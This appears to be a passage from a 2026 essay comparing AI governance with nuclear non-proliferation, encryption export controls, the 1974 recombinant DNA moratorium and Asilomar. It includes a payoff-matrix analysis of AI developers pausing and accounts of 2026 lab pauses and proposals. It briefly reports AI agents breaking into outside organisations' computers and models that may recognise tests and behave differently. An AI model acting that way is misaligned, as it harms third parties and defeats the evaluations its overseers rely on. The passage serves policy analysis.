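The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that fatalists treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says that it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its technologies. Whether this trend will continue is speculative, but it fairly describes what happened after 1945, when governments created inspection agencies and treaties that had no close precedent.

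### Nuclear weapons: from secrecy to nine states

The first attempt to stop the atomic bomb relied on scientists withholding their research. In early 1939, soon after news reached America that uranium nuclei could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish on the subject. He feared that each splitting nucleus would release neutrons that split others, and that physicists in Nazi Germany would realise this made a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. By the end of the month, German physicists had written to their government about nuclear explosives.

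Secrecy worked better after 1940, when American journals began holding back papers. Fermi's finding that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor was not published, while German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably contributed to later censorship.

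Spies took the design of the American plutonium bomb from the Los Alamos laboratory, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Espionage probably saved Soviet scientists only a year or two, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons counts against the fatalists, who have had the stronger case up to this point. In March 1963, when four states had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Six decades later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. About thirty states have explored or pursued nuclear weapons at some time, so most of them stopped.

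| State | What it gave up | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A weapons programme, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, an expectation of Western help |
| South Korea | A weapons programme, in the 1970s | American threats to reduce support |
| Taiwan | A weapons programme, finally in 1988 | American pressure |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | Fewer threats abroad, the approaching end of apartheid |
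| Argentina and Brazil | Programmes that could have led to weapons, by the early 1990s | Civilian government, mutual inspections |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet warheads on their territory, by 1996 | Money, security assurances, diplomatic pressure |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design, from 2003 | Sanctions, fear of attack |

### Why did so few states build the bomb?

The spread of nuclear weapons can be limited partly because their explosive material is very hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically nearly identical, so ordinary chemical reactions can't separate them. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, each of which separates the slightly lighter uranium-235 a little further. A weapons programme typically needs thousands of centrifuges to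 reach about 90% uranium-235. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project spent over 80% of its money on plants for making these materials and about 4% on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs.

Designing a bomb is easier than producing the fissile material for it. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design one from public sources. In less than three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Libya later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but never enriched enough uranium for a weapon.

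The scarcity of fissile material explains why terrorist groups and most poor states have no bomb, but not why Japan, which owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, has none. Alliances are a better explanation for Japan. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons, so these countries get much of the protection without building a bomb. It has also threatened to withdraw support from allies that tried to build one. American protection weakens the competitive pressure Dafoe describes, because an ally without a bomb doesn't have to face its rivals alone.

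The contribution of treaties is harder to measure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Most members of the treaty accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

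Many members probably signed because they had already decided against the bomb, so the treaty achieved less than its long list of signatures suggests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and Iraq ran a secret programme as a member. But inspections reassure governments that their neighbours are not building weapons either, which removes one of the main reasons to start a programme. Some governments that weren't reassured used force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

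Luck played some part. The Soviet Union could have broken up less peacefully, with several new states determined to keep its warheads. Uranium could have been easier to enrich, which would have brought Bostrom's imaginary bomb made from glass and a battery closer to reality. We have only one history of the nuclear age, so nobody can say how often it would have ended with nine nuclear states rather than twenty-five. But luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole record, because so many governments gave up their programmes over several decades, often for reasons their officials wrote down.

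Barnett and colleagues cite the "many countries" that developed nuclear weapons and kept stockpiling them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, under 5% of the world's states, and the global stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Their narrower claim holds, because nobody prevented the bomb's invention and no great power has given it up. A fatalist can also argue that Japan and Germany go without the bomb only because an ally's weapons protect them. And going without it may become harder. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders in return for its disarmament, and majorities of South Koreans regularly tell pollsters they want their country to have its own bomb. But a world with nine nuclear states is safer than one with twenty-five, and fatalists are wrong to treat the difference as mere delay.

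### Encryption: how controls failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For centuries both parties needed the same secret key, which they had to exchange safely in advance. Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key opens it. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked this out in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, another case of independent discovery, so secrecy had delayed public knowledge by only a few years.

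A longer key is harder to guess because each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle time on a network of computers to break such a key in eight days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many combinations, far too many for the same method to work.

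In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't restrict books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into software.

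The government also tried to supply encryption that it could unlock. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Private buyers were free to choose other products, and most did, although Barnett and colleagues describe the chip as a mandatory back door. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the chip used only a 16-bit checksum to verify the data that investigators needed. A user could find fake data that passed the check after about 65,000 attempts on average, and so keep the encryption while locking investigators out. The project was effectively over by 1996.

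Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. Officials had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, and he argued that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. A district judge agreed in 1996, as did two of three appeal judges in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but did not settle the law.

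The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. By then the old limits were mainly hurting American firms. A 1999 survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

The restrictions did keep weak encryption in widespread use for most of a decade, and web software went on supporting the old export-grade keys long afterwards. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some modern browsers and websites use those keys. The restrictions failed to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals, and they left ordinary users less secure.

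### Why software escaped and uranium did not

A kilogram of enriched uranium can only be in one place, so inspectors can notice if it is stolen, and a buyer who uses it up needs more. Someone who copies a program leaves the original in place and can make a million more copies at almost no cost. Inspectors cannot count these copies and governments cannot recall them.

A technology can spread much further if other states can copy it from the first to develop it. Suppose that twenty states each have a 5% chance of developing a technology, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one does. This is the fatalist's point, and it holds for any technology. But if every state has to build its own, the expected number that have it is 20 × 0.05, or one. If the first state to succeed publishes something the others can copy,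 and all of them do, the expected number is 20 × 0.64, or about thirteen.

In practice, states don't decide independently whether to build nuclear weapons. China's bomb encouraged India to build one, and India's encouraged Pakistan, the kind of chain reaction Kennedy feared. Treaties and alliances can break such a chain when each state needs years and a large factory to follow its neighbour, but with software there is no time to intervene.

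### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

People who propose controls on AI often use nuclear precedents. Hatz reviews 43 works that do this. They cover early attempts at control, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Their proposals include an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a version of mutual deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence.

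Many of these works also explain why the comparison fails. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and no disaster has produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is valuable because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers lessons from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

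Two features of Hatz's review weaken this conclusion. She included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so researchers who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to be in the sample. She also counts it as a valuable lesson when a nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI, and by that standard almost any comparison would be valuable. Some of the warnings are still specific enough to use. For example, Toby Ord, one of the reviewed authors, infers from the Soviet spies at Los Alamos that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work, because its rivals would be close behind.

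Another argument against using non-proliferation as a model for AI, besides the difficulty of inspection, is that AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries nuclear electricity in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check that a power station isn't supplying a weapons programme. But an AI model that helps a company find flaws in its own software may also find them in other people's. A country denied the model loses that benefit and may be less able to defend itself against those who have it. Hatz notes that a club of technologically advanced states could also deepen global inequality, a complaint many countries already make about the nuclear treaty.

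These objections are strong against a general ban on spreading AI but weaker against limits on a few especially dangerous systems. Nuclear policy focused on controlling the material that every bomb needs, rather than on stopping the spread of physics. Some researchers think advanced chips could play the same role for AI.

### Chips and open-weight models

| | Enriched uranium | Encryption software | Advanced AI chips | Open-weight models |
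|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of another copy** | High | Almost nothing | High | Almost nothing |
| **Needs a specialised plant** | Yes | No | Yes | To train, but not to copy |
| **Inspectors can count it** | Yes | No | With difficulty | No |
| **Control after release** | Possible | Very little | Possible | Very little |

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in ways that could help governments control AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the best AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In a study described by Hatz, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it was with nuclear weapons if inspectors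 focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance.

But chips give off no radiation, so they are easier to hide than uranium, and smugglers have already moved some past American controls. Chips also have many legitimate buyers. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI performance. A limit that keeps a capability out of reach this year may not do so in three years, so controls on chips are better at delaying rivals than at excluding them.

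Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are more like PGP. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Enriched uranium can't be copied and sent over the internet as weights can. But the largest models need expensive hardware to run, while PGP ran on a home computer. And one programmer could write PGP, but only a well-funded organisation can train a leading model. Governments therefore have a chance to intervene before release that they never had with Zimmermann. To use it, they need every developer near the frontier to cooperate, because a single release gives everyone else the weights.

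The time gained by restricting only the most advanced closed models depends on how far behind the open ones are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures are now about a year old and depend on the tests used. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, so the gap in practical ability may be larger.

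Even the longer estimate is short compared with the time nuclear weapons took to spread. The Soviet Union, helped by stolen designs, took four years to match the American bomb, and China took nineteen. A few months may be enough for companies to find and repair many of the software flaws that a new model could exploit, though it would not have been enough to test and authorise the first Covid vaccines.

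## Genetic engineering and AI training: when developers pause their own work

Governments tried to control nuclear weapons and encryption from outside the laboratory. In 1974 a group of biologists took the rarer step of asking their whole profession to stop certain genetic engineering experiments before anyone had been hurt. Most of the work resumed within a year, under rules the scientists had largely written themselves. People who want AI developers to slow down in 2026 are making a similar request of companies that have much more to lose than the biologists did.

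### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, splice in a gene from another species and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided. They hoped to make bacteria produce useful substances such as human insulin. But they could also give a bacterium genes it would never have acquired in nature.

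In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg had no good answer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated a method for putting foreign DNA into bacteria that was simple enough for many laboratories to copy, so Berg's restraint alone could no longer do much to prevent such experiments.

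In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They had no power to enforce these requests, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

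The request was fairly easy to follow. It did not affect most of molecular biology and was meant to last only until the meeting. It came from people who were giving up their own experiments. Scientists also had a selfish reason to comply, since a dangerous bacterium would probably infect the people working with it first.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nobody there could say how dangerous the research was, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) gave this as the reason for caution in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They proposed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

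| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| **Low** | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| **Moderate** | DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, weakened bacteria |
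| **High** | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| **Too high for now** | DNA from very dangerous germs, genes for toxins | Postpone the experiment |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Walls and filters can fail, so the scientists also wanted bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They insisted that each strain be rigorously tested before anyone relied on it. They expected the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as they learned more.

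The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, with similarly graded precautions. Researchers then tested some of the fears. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. The epidemic from escaped bacteria that people had feared in 1974 never happened.

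Watson soon regretted signing the letter and said there had been no evidence of danger. That was true, but nobody had looked for it properly when he signed. Delaying some experiments by a year or two to find out whether they were dangerous seems reasonable, especially as the rules were easy to loosen afterwards.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Many critics thought scientists should not have been regulating themselves. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that people could attend only by invitation, and that the organisers chose mainly scientists who were doing or considering such research, along with experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 21 were journalists, so the meeting was hardly secret, but it had no representatives of the public. The participants voted on the recommendations by a show of hands. Senator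 Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they were making public policy in private.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local residents, none of them in the field, heard evidence from both sides. The board recommended letting the work continue with a few extra precautions. The scientists had reached nearly the same conclusion, which suggests that they could have invited outsiders without much risk to their research.

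The other common criticism is that the agenda was too narrow. Ethics and law shared one of the five subject areas, and the organisers excluded biological weapons and the alteration of human genes from the discussion. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Asilomar's rules could reduce the risk of an accident but did nothing about deliberate misuse. The organisers could reply that four days were barely enough to agree about accidents, which is a fair defence of the meeting but doesn't justify treating it as a complete model for governing a technology.

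### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Like Winner and Hughes, he thought a technology is easiest to change while it is new. But at that stage people don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could detect early and correct easily, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. The recombinant DNA rules fit this advice well. Scientists adopted them before an industry existed to resist them, and the NIH could drop a precaution once tests showed it was unnecessary. Synthetic fertiliser is the opposite case, because much of the world relied on it before anyone understood the pollution it caused.

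The dilemma helps explain a disagreement about when to slow AI down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea made little sense then. He argues that the AI of 2023 was too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying it to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two would now be well spent.

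This is a good argument about the value of information, but it omits that waiting can make a slowdown harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes roughly 40% of the American stock market's value to companies whose prospects investors link to AI. Anyone who slows AI down now has to disappoint far more investors than in 2023. The Asilomar scientists also avoided Amodei's choice between acting early and acting with knowledge by imposing strict rules first and doing the tests under them.

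### Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, April 2000) that people should give up some research altogether, rather than pause it temporarily. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) and robotics, including intelligent machines. An engineered germ or a self-copying machine could keep multiplying, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. These technologies would also depend mainly on knowledge, so a small group might be able to use them without a large factory or rare materials.

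Joy called his remedy relinquishment. He wanted societies to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, inspect laboratories for compliance, and have scientists swear not to work on weapons of mass destruction. His precedent was President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The United States did stop, and its decision led to an international ban, but the ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and expanded its programme. The case therefore supports his demand for verification better than his hope that one country's example would be enough.

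John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a historian of technology, replied to Joy the same year in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of following the technology and ignoring the society around it. They said genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable, until European shoppers, farmers and campaigners forced companies to retreat. Self-copying nanomachines hardly existed outside theory. Joy had also assumed that faster computers would produce robots able to act independently, but the software of the time was very bad at this.

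Brown and Duguid's main point, that societies respond to technology as it develops, is hard to deny, but some of their examples have held up better than others. Nanotechnology has stayed closer to their expectations than to Joy's. But the retreat from genetically modified food was mostly European, and farmers elsewhere increased their plantings of modified crops from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to more than 200 million in 2023. Software can now act independently for hours, sometimes in ways its developers did not want. Given that change, Brown and Duguid's optimism is justified only if institutions respond about as fast as the technology improves, and the two gave little reason to expect that.

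### A game with two developers

Even developers who agree about the danger may find it hard to stop. Suppose two of them must each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, measured in whatever mix of profit, prestige and public benefit it cares about. A developer that races alone captures the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, they compete away most of the gains and get 1 each.

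| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets one more point by racing than by pausing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline and a simple version of the fatalist argument.

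But these payoffs leave out the danger that makes anyone want to pause. Suppose that if either developer races, both face an expected loss of 2. That could be a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 20. Subtract 2 from both players in every box where someone races:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

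If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, because the danger is there anyway and pausing would only add a commercial defeat. So there are two stable outcomes: both developers pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't.

It is easy to work out how much trust they need. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause, and let *L* be the expected loss. By pausing, A always gives up one point. In return it avoids the loss, but only if B pauses as well. Pausing is therefore better for A when

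*p* × *L* > 1, or *p* > 1/*L*

With a loss of 2, A will pause only if B seems more likely than not to pause. With a loss of 4, a 25% chance is enough. If the loss is below 1, A won't pause even if certain that B will, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Pausing is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose A has five rivals, any one of them can cause the loss by racing, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a loss of 2, the chance that all five pause must exceed 50% for pausing to be A's better choice. If the rivals decide independently, A must be about 87% sure that each one will pause.

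A developer will also count only the losses it expects to bear itself. A company can't lose more than everything it has, but a disaster could do far more harm than that to everyone else. A risk that looks like a 4 to the public may therefore look like a 0.5 to shareholders. Biologists in 1974 had less of this problem, because they and their students would have been the first to fall ill.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

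Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases in which it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June it said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats the June offer as the start of a possible agreement. The offer also matches the best strategy in the second game for a developer that doubts its rivals, which is to pause with them but not alone.

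In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped to shape the wording. Experts told Fortune (2026) that companies needed neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to everyone at once and allow a slowdown to be verified.

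Critics replied that the signatories could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, found this to be the most common complaint, and quoted the technology executive Steven Sinofsky's mocking summary: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The complaint has some force, since in 1974 Berg and his colleagues stopped first and asked others to join them. But it isn't hypocritical to race while asking for a binding agreement, because someone in the second game who expects others to race would race too, and would still prefer everyone to stop.

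OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down without an agreement, after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended some training for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September OpenAI paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

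These pauses count against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. But they were short, and the companies had their own reasons to repair systems that had just failed. Companies would find it much harder to give up a lead to prevent a disaster that may never happen than to take a few weeks to fix a known fault.

### Amodei's plan and the people who rejected it

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, but said he was not asking them to halt training. His main reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, which could leave safety research behind. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic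 immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In the game, they matter because they could raise *p*. A developer that can see its rival's training has less need to guess. They would not change *L*, so they would do little to persuade anyone who thinks the danger is small.

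Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His position is consistent if each company's mistakes mostly hurt that company, because each can then decide for itself when to wait. That assumption is much less plausible for agents that break into other people's computers.

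President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a race with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for preserving American dominance. The suspicion is not surprising, since Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan for similar reasons.

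David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down without asking for permission, and said their demand for a legal framework could look like extortion, according to the Israeli news report *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* in ynet. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies should not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, though they would need Washington's help to coordinate with other countries.

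Competition law is an obstacle to anything more formal. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the justification. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way, and points out that the Supreme Court once refused to accept public safety as a defense of engineers' ban on competitive bidding. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it hasn't made an agreement with competitors. Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain threshold, most of the problem would disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves.

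### What happened in November

In late November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI research, wrote that superintelligence was close and that the next year's choices would matter enormously. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his post, which also says, "This path is not inevitable". He criticised people in the industry who assume that superintelligence is coming anyway and that they can only make it safe. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. His rejection of fatalism is still striking, because people who build a technology can easily excuse their work by calling the technology inevitable.

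On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law that would require testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, with exceptions for safety work.

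Amodei called six weeks substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At the new speed, a company could stop all work for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old speed. Anthropic will also continue smaller research projects during the six weeks.

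Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The post also points out that Anthropic's stock market listing documents, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the announcement less of a sacrifice but more believable, since companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

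The evaluators were supposed to solve this problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer would separate two objections that Amodei tends to give together. Better verification could address the objection that rivals would not stop, but not the objection that stopping would sacrifice AI's benefits.

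OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of thresholds, and could raise the limits as safety improved. The idea resembles the containment levels of 1975, although the Asilomar scientists classified particular experiments and OpenAI wants to classify whole systems.

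That requires a way to measure how capable a system is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But the result depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Skill at predicting text is also only indirect evidence of what a model could do if it escaped control, so thresholds would need other tests.

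### Where the comparison with Asilomar fails

The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law because it funded the research. In 1981 it withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most followed them voluntarily. Leading AI developers are nearly all private, and no public agency funds enough of their work to threaten them in the same way. A government could use licences or control of chips instead, but it would have to pass laws or negotiate agreements, and would face more organised opposition.

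Biologists also had much less money at stake. A scientist who waited in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, and perhaps a prize, but nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA. The entire NIH budget in 1975 was about $2 billion, or roughly $13 billion in today's money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single share sale in November 2026. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, so investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Investors might react differently to a two-year pause.

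Testing was easier in the 1970s too. Scientists could give bacteria to mice, count the infections and relax a rule if the mice stayed healthy. Developers can test AI models far more often than scientists could run those experiments, but a model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

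The timing of the rules may matter most. Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, the year the NIH issued its guidelines. When it sold shares to the public in 1980, raising $35 million, scientists had already been working under those guidelines for four years. Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares while its chief executive was still asking Congress for a law.

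## Electric power: how slowly general-purpose technologies change an economy

The time governments have to write rules for AI depends partly on how quickly it changes the economy. People who expect slow change usually cite electricity. American manufacturers first used electric motors around 1883, but output per hour in their factories did not start growing unusually fast until about 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. In an earlier draft, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

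### Why one large motor gained little

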